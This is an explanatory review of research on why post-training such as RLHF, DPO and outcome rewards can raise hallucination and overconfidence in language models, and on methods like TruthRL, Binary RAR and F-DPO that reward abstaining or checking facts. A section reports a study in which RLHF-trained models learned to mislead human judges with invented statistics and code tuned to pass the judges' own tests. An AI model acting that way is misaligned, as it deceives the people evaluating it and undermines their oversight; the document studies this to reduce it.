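In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the ones it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it became more likely to give wrong answers about things it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm. This is good evidence that imitating unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination, and it suggests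 that the damage depends on the choice of examples and the length of training. The experiment did not test whether rewards teach a model to abstain.

That second half of the argument depends on made-up answers receiving low scores, which a reward model trained on people's preferences does not guarantee. InstructGPT's behaviour suggests that its reward taught it to sound cautious, which is less useful than abstaining. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT was too cautious, replying that there was no way to predict it accurately. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said there was no clear answer, but then cited invented experts on the benefits.

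### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a pretrained model with the same model after "post-training", the later training stages that include RLHF. On TruthfulQA, the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, while the version with RLHF did much better. In the report's examples, GPT-4 rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, but it chose Presley instead of Perkins as the surname of a guitarist called Elvis whose father was an actor.

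OpenAI's GPT-4 system card reports about 60% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 30% for "an earlier version". It does not identify that version as the pretrained model, so the 30-point difference can't be attributed to RLHF. OpenAI also did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the RLHF data.

Another reason not to credit the gain to human preferences alone is that OpenAI used GPT-4 to help make some of the comparisons for its reward model. Each of these comparisons paired an answer that contained hallucinations with a new one that GPT-4 judged to be free of them. Part of the feedback therefore came from AI and targeted hallucination specifically, which most of the InstructGPT contractors' rankings did not.

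Calibration got worse over the same training, meaning that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers matched less closely how often those answers were right. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The pretrained and RLHF models were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so it seems unlikely that GPT-4 had lost much knowledge.

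These two results are compatible, because a model can learn to reject well-known myths and still be too sure of its other answers. However, OpenAI measured GPT-4 only before and after all of post-training, so it is unclear whether SFT or RLHF worsened its calibration.

### Separating the stages in open models

Two studies of open models disagree on that question. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that SFT significantly damaged calibration, and that up to three passes of RLHF afterwards made it no worse. The damage was greater when the SFT examples were synthetic and poorly distributed.

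*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The version trained on preference pairs with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated.

The researchers measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer rather than in a single token. For each question, they sampled many answers from the model and used a second model to group those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The tested model's confidence was the share of samples in the largest group.

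Nakkiran and colleagues ran this test on models from several families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated in any of these formats.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the pretraining loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer. Pretraining should remove such errors if they are easy for the model to detect and correct. Nakkiran and colleagues have formally proved one step of the explanation and have partial support for the others.

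Preference training has no such correction. The formula Lambert derives for the best possible model under RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward / β), which can make the model overconfident. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the first is right on 60% of such questions. If the reward model scores the first answer higher by just 0.2, and β is 0.1, the odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to about 11. The model now gives that answer 92% of the time, but the answer is still right on only 60% of such questions. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't score confident wording higher.

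SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which may be why the SFT version of Mistral-7B stayed better calibrated. The 2023 result suggests that SFT's effect on calibration depends on the training examples. The two studies also used different models, training methods and measures of confidence, so they don't settle which stage usually worsens calibration. Newer models do show GPT-4's overall pattern of good calibration after pretraining and worse after post-training. Neither study counted false statements, so they can't show whether RLHF still raises closed-domain hallucination above the level after SFT, as it did in InstructGPT.

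Some of the lost calibration may be recoverable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when GPT-4 was asked to state its confidence as a number, that number was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers rescaled the probabilities to improve their calibration. GPT-4 therefore still had usable information about its uncertainty after post-training, although its token probabilities no longer reflected it well.

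The chat format may also account for part of the effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested fine-tuned models only in that format, in which the model plays an assistant replying to a user. Comparing them with a pretrained model could therefore mix up the effects of the training and the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, which is one sign that the format matters.

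## Why preference and outcome rewards can favour confident errors

A reward can track quality well on average and still train a model to make things up. Suppose judges approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of convincing false answers, 20% of abstentions and 10% of clumsy false answers. Correct answers get the most approval, so the judges seem reliable. But when the model doesn't know the answer, it can realistically only abstain or say something false, and judges approve convincing falsehoods three times as often as abstentions. If the reward equals the approval rate and β is 0.1, then under the formula for the optimal RLHF model, the odds of a convincing falsehood over an abstention rise about 55-fold.

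### Errors that judges miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with human judges. They trained two open models, each with 7 billion parameters, using SFT and then PPO. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, and problems had an average of 34 tests each.

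For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest official tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

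Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the arguments and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose and the judges made more mistakes:

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
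|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between two answers. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

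The passage model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and judges found the later ones more convincing. In an argument about open-access publishing, for example, the model gave made-up statistics after RLHF, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. These were closed-domain hallucinations, so the judges could check them against the passage, but three minutes was too short to read its 5,000 tokens carefully.

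The programs changed in a similar way. After RLHF, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test, while the one written after RLHF passed only 27% of the official tests but all of the judge's.

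Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and the share of wrong outputs judged correct rose much less. This is good evidence that the cause was the gap between the reward and the truth, not PPO itself.

The judges might have caught more errors with more time, but Wen and colleagues point out that developers often use feedback from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison. A more serious limitation is that the programming reward only imitated human judgement. It did so fairly well. Its correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between judges.

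### Reward models that score confidence highly

A reward model can also favour confident answers directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first compared two open models before and after preference training, one with PPO and the other with DPO. Each version answered commonsense multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. The scores were spread fairly widely before preference training but were mostly at the top of the scale afterwards.

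To look for the cause, Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a confidence score, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The reward models consistently rated the same answer higher when its stated confidence was high, even if it was the answer people had rejected. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the models picked the worse answer much more often than without the added line.

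Reward models rarely see explicit confidence scores in training, so this bias probably carries over from ordinary wording. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper on why language models fail, says that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M trains the reward model further on four versions of each preference pair, in which the preferred and the rejected answer each appear with high and low confidence. If R is the reward model's score, the loss is

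−log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

This loss falls when the reward model favours high confidence on the preferred answer and low confidence on the rejected one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence line, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2 and an answer scores 1. If the model states 90% confidence, the reward falls to 0.2, but if it states 10% confidence, the reward rises to 1.8.

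Leng and colleagues tested both corrections on two small open models and six question sets. Ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy over SFT but worsened calibration. Both corrections gave better calibration than ordinary PPO, with similar or higher accuracy. On a set of school maths problems, PPO-M reduced one model's expected calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

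Neither correction uses information about which answers are true. PPO-M treats the preferred answer as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C does the same for any answer that scores above average. If judges prefer a convincing falsehood, both methods will teach the model to state high confidence in it.

A model can also become overconfident without making more false statements, so it matters whether ordinary preference training increases errors too. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) tests ordinary DPO as a baseline for its own method. DPO raised the hallucination rate, as scored by an AI judge, in five of seven open models. It lowered the rate in the other two, which had by far the highest starting rates, at over 40%. So preference training may help a model that makes many errors to begin with.

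### Rewarding agreement

Human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to a review of the causes of hallucination in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding agreement damages calibration by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The model received +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty.

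The effect was tiny, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error rose from 0.097 before training to 0.103 after. If the training had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time. A control model that Sahoo fine-tuned on correct trivia answers scored 0.099.

Sahoo suspects that the training was too weak, because the model had resisted the planted answers from the start, correcting them in two of three sampled prompts. The experiment also used only one model, and the test questions didn't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. It therefore provides almost no evidence that rewarding agreement harms calibration in general, though it can't rule out a moderate effect. For comparison, GPT-4's calibration error rose about ten times as much over all of its post-training.

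### Scores that reward a guess

A reward can favour false confidence even when the grader never makes a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

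Their account starts with pretraining, and explains why a pretrained model would make false statements even if its training text contained none. The model assigns a probability to every statement, so one could use it as a classifier that accepts statements above some probability and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues test this imagined classifier on a half-and-half mix of true statements and random false ones. They prove that, roughly,

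rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of classification errors

This holds if the model is well calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones. If someone's birthday isn't in the training text, no classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so a calibrated model that names a date will usually get it wrong.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model should hallucinate at a rate of at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text, which is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

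Post-training could correct this by teaching the model to abstain, but ordinary scoring discourages abstention. If abstentions and wrong answers both score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader with a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful answer, which could include an abstention, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains factual errors.

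Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, along with a penalty for errors. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect a guess to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, as in the earlier example of Goldberg's reward scheme (the 2025 version gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula). If the model has a 60% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.6 on average without the penalty but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 with it, so under the penalty the model should abstain. AA-Omniscience's index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to t = 0.5, but the benchmark is unusual in penalizing errors.

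The 2026 version shows how much the scoring rule matters with two of OpenAI's own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would count, o4-mini's accuracy stayed at about 20% and GPT-5-mini's rose slightly above it. GPT-5-mini had originally scored lower because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

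They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Grok 4 had the largest drop in accuracy, from 49% to 36%, while its score with one point deducted for each error rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

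### Objections to the argument

The weakest part of this argument is the step from test scores to model behaviour. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the original work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose models and training methods by their scores. That is plausible, but the 2026 experiment shows only that accuracy scores would discourage one method. It doesn't show that a developer has rejected such a method for this reason, or how much hallucination would fall if benchmarks changed.

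Changing the scoring may also not be enough. When the question stated the scoring rule and the equivalent penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. They still overestimated their chances of being right even when told the penalty. Better scoring would reduce this only if developers trained the models to do well under it.

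By abstaining on most questions, GPT-5-mini avoided 56 percentage points of wrong answers and gave up about 6 points of right ones. It could not have done so without some usable information about which of its answers were likely to be false. This is strong evidence against the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) that a language model contains only relations between words, and so has no mechanism for detecting when it has moved from completing a pattern to stating a falsehood. The paper rejects the incentive explanation altogether on those grounds.

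Another objection is that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, which seems to include abstentions.

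Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask an assistant a question. A model could therefore learn to abstain appropriately when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, but still guess in ordinary use.

### The same rule as a training reward

Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss tests, but many outcome rewards use the same rule, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The incentive then acts on the model directly rather than through developers' choices.

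GRPO, for example, measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward lies above or below the average for a group of answers to the same question. This figure, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times and produces one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one abstention.

| | Advantage with rewards of 1 for right and 0 otherwise | Advantage with −3 for wrong answers |
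|---|---|---|
| Right guess | +2.65 | +2.03 |
| Abstention | −0.38 | +1.38 |
| Each wrong guess | −0.38 | −0.57 |

With the usual reward, training reduces the probability of the abstention as much as that of a wrong guess. If every guess had been wrong, all eight answers would have scored 0 and the reward would have had no effect, so this reward never makes an abstention more likely. With the penalty, the abstention becomes more likely. TruthRL and some other training methods use a three-way reward of this kind.

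OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, drew attention to this problem. They were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI recorded higher hallucination rates for them than for its earlier reasoning model, o1. On SimpleQA, o4-mini attempted 97% of the questions and got most of them wrong, as one would expect from a model that had learned to guess. But OpenAI changed many things between these releases, so the rise can't be attributed to outcome rewards. The rise also didn't last. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model released a few months later, abstained on most of the same questions.

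Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, where they measured one model throughout outcome-reward training. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each problem. The model's accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Expected calibration error can fall during such training just because the model gets more answers right. Ma and colleagues therefore used a version that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so training made an already badly overconfident model moderately worse. They tested one small model on one short competition, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

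Outcome rewards can favour confident errors even when the grader makes no mistakes. The calibrated model described earlier gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If the first answer is right on 60% of such questions and the second on the other 40%, the model's average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving the first answer would raise the average to 0.60, so an outcome reward pushes the model to 100% confidence in that answer.

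A right-or-wrong reward does not encourage a model to preserve its uncertainty, as Ma and colleagues argue. But they go too far when they claim to prove that, unless training also rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. A model that divided its probability among several correct responses would earn the same reward.

They also show that for an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy tend to conflict with changes that improve calibration. In their experiments, two earlier methods that combined both goals in one training signal improved calibration but lost some accuracy compared with ordinary GRPO.

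Their own method has the model state its confidence after answering, and trains the answer and the confidence statement with separate rewards. The confidence reward depends partly on how many of the group's answers were right, which is a steadier signal than the correctness of a single answer. On five maths benchmarks, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's average calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. The model still gives wrong answers, but it estimates more realistically how likely they are to be right.

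## Training for factual accuracy with automated feedback

"AI feedback" can mean two different methods. An AI judge can pick the answer it prefers, as a person would, or check each answer against documents. In controlled experiments, training on general preferences has done little to reduce hallucination. Training on document checks has reduced it substantially in small models, partly because the models learn to say less.

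### General preferences from an AI judge

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the same small model, Google's PaLM 2 XS, with both kinds of feedback. One reward model learned from people's choices between answers, and the other from the choices of PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. The large model saw each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position, and Lee and colleagues averaged the two results. People then evaluated the trained models:

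| | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two methods directly on summaries and helpful replies, they had no significant preference for either.

While reading summaries of Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details where the RLAIF model didn't. One RLHF summary gave the writer's age as 20, although the post neither stated nor implied it. In a small follow-up test, people ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote each summary. The difference between the models was not significant, so the study provides no good evidence that AI feedback reduces hallucination more than human feedback.

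Summaries are also easier to check, because the judge has the original post. When a model answers from memory, even an AI judge that perfectly reproduced people's choices would also reproduce their tendency to accept convincing errors.

As one of their baselines, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on ratings from a general AI judge, which scored the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10. After this training, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by only 0.1 because the judge gave more weight to detail.

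### Preference pairs chosen for accuracy

One way to make feedback depend on facts is to score several answers for accuracy and train the model to prefer the more accurate ones. Two early examples are *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) and FLAME (Lin et al., 2024), which both build preference pairs from factuality scores and train on them with DPO. FLAME has several training stages and uses separate rewards for factual accuracy and for following instructions.

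The DPO loss follows from the formula for the best possible RLHF model, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(answer) × e^(reward / β). Solving that formula for the reward gives β × log(π / π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when one compares a preferred answer w with a rejected answer l, which leaves a reward gap of β × m, where

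m = log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))

Putting this gap into the usual loss for a reward model gives

DPO loss = −log σ(β × m)

Before training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends on which answer was labeled as preferred, so factual accuracy affects it only if accuracy determined the label.

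Chen and colleagues also included this approach among their baselines. They sampled eight answers to each prompt, checked the claims against web pages, and paired the two answers of similar length that differed most in accuracy. DPO on these pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's unsupported claims from 61.9% to 53.4% and its wrong short answers from 60.6% to 57.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the fixed dataset, in which all the answers come from the starting model and even the preferred ones contain errors.

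F-DPO, a method from Chaduvula and colleagues, corrects ordinary preference pairs. It uses GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1), then makes two changes to DPO.

The first change is to swap any pair in which the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. If an annotator chose a confident statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia over the single word "Canberra", F-DPO makes "Canberra" the preferred answer. The second change is to subtract a margin λ from m when the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not:

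F-DPO loss = −log σ(β × (m − λ × Δh)), where Δh = h_l − h_w

For all other pairs, Δh is 0 and the loss is the same as in DPO. The margin matters because DPO's push to separate two answers fades as they move apart. Its strength is proportional to σ(−β × m), which is under 1% of its maximum at m = 50 if β is 0.1. With the λ of 100 that Chaduvula and colleagues used, the push at that point is still above 99% of its maximum.

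On a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, F-DPO reduced Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 0.302. Swapping pairs alone gave 0.280 and the margin alone gave 0.150, so most of the improvement came from the margin.

The fall to 0.084 probably overstates the gain in factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and graded the results, counting an answer as hallucinated if it scored below 5 out of 10. Its scores correlated well with people's on a sample (r = 0.8), but they reflected more than factual accuracy. It gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that helped with breaking encryption, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts, and gave a refusal a 9. It also rated 49% of the starting model's answers on this test set as inadequate in general, compared with 12% after F-DPO, so the training seems to have fixed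 some broader problem.

Results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests, support this doubt. F-DPO raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate there from an already low 0.017 to 0.030, or from about 14 answers to 24. Of the seven models tested, four improved on AlpacaEval and three got worse, mostly by very little. F-DPO did better on TruthfulQA, where it raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

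### Binary RAR: one check of the whole answer

Chen and colleagues' own method uses fresh answers throughout training instead of a fixed set of pairs. They call the reward Binary RAR, for "binary retrieval-augmented reward". It works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 goes through WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and picks out requests whose answers contain checkable facts.
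2. For each request, a Google search based on the existing answer finds up to ten web pages. Chen and colleagues store the pages, and drop the request if there are fewer than three.
3. During training, the model writes eight answers to the request.
4. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
5. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the request, the answer and the passages together. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.
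6. GRPO updates the model, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

GRPO turns the rewards r_1 to r_n for one prompt into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1…r_n) / (standard deviation of r_1…r_n)

If two of the eight answers pass the check, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that pass get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58.

Every token in an answer shares its advantage. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

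min(ρ × A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × KL

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This removes the incentive to change a token's probability much further in a single update. The KL term works as in RLHF.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1, whereas the usual outcome reward gives it 0. A correct answer also receives 1, so the reward alone doesn't favor answering over abstaining, even when the model could answer correctly. Any tendency to answer in those cases has to come from the starting model. In the formula for the best possible model, two answers with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. If the starting model was 12 times as likely to answer a question correctly as to abstain, the ideal trained model would be too.

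These are Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. The first column averages two sets of long answers, and the second averages two sets of short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's open-ended answers.

| | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
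| DPO on accuracy pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| RL with a general AI judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| RL with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| RL with Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

Training with VeriScore, the claim-by-claim metric, as a continuous reward reduced unsupported claims almost as much as Binary RAR did, but it made the model's open-ended answers much worse.

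Binary RAR does not penalize invented details that don't appear in any stored page, but the evaluation would have counted them as errors because it used a different grader and required evidence for each claim.

For short questions, the improvement came mainly from abstaining. When the prompt invited the trained model to say "I don't know", it abstained on 55% of questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge. Abstaining was less precise on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it removed about 22 percentage points of wrong answers and about 5 of right ones.

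### TruthRL: a separate score for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Under GRPO, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group of responses sampled for a question. Its advantage is +0.90 in a group with one right answer, six wrong answers and one abstention, and −0.44 in a group with five right, two wrong and one abstention. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to attempt the ones it usually gets right.

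They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B when it received retrieved pages with each question:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| RL, −1 for abstaining or being wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
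| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The last two rows use the same method but score abstaining differently, so they isolate the effect of that score well. Without a separate score for abstaining, the model answered more questions correctly but almost stopped abstaining. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, that model gave false answers nearly every time, while the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of them.

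Retrieved pages also account for part of the result. When the models answered from memory, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, but right answers also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. The RLHF baseline answered 57.8% of questions wrong, more than the untrained model.

Raising the score for an abstention reduces wrong answers but also right ones. On CRAG, a score of −0.5 gave 57.7% right answers and 26.9% wrong ones, while +0.5 gave 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. A developer could choose the score according to how much harm an error would do. Wei and colleagues also tried to identify in advance the questions the model couldn't answer, by sampling 256 answers to each, and rewarded abstentions on those. This did not help, probably because the labels stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training.

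They also compared training on fixed data with training on fresh answers. On the same four question sets, DPO on fixed data had a hallucination rate of 51.1%. Rebuilding the preference pairs after each round lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. TruthRL, which used fresh answers throughout, reached 18.8%. This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation of why DPO achieved so little.

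### FSPO: checks on each reasoning step

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, check the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, using a method called factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO). A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and scores it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Filler such as "Wait" gets 0. The reward for the whole response is

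reward = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

GRPO converts this reward into an advantage, which FSPO then adjusts sentence by sentence. If the response has a positive advantage but a sentence contradicts the evidence, FSPO reverses the sign for that sentence's tokens. It also reverses the sign for a supported sentence in a response with a negative advantage. For example, in a response with an advantage of +1.2, a false sentence gets −1.2, so training makes it less likely even though the final answer was right.

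Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 maths problems. The model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on the maths benchmark MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. These gains combine the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning and the sentence checks. A separate comparison on the same training data is better evidence for the sentence-level adjustment, because FSPO beat both GRPO with only the answer reward and GRPO with the combined reward but no sign reversal.

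Li and Ng also argue that reasoning training in general increases hallucination, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compare released models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and several of the reasoning models learned by imitating R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning. One of these scored 11.6% on a test that asks which of two answers is correct. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably failed to answer in the required form.

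In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that checking the model's reasoning, compared with checking only its final answer, improved faithfulness to a supplied text but made answers to open questions less accurate. They suspect that the checker counted tentative steps as false claims even though the model later corrected them. They got more balanced results by having the model summarise its reasoning and checking the summary.

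Another objection is that these methods need outside evidence, which is hard to obtain for many subjects. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a version of GRPO based on whether the model's steps are consistent with one another. Consistency is easier to check than truth, but a model that repeats the same false belief every time is also consistent.

### How much true content the models lose

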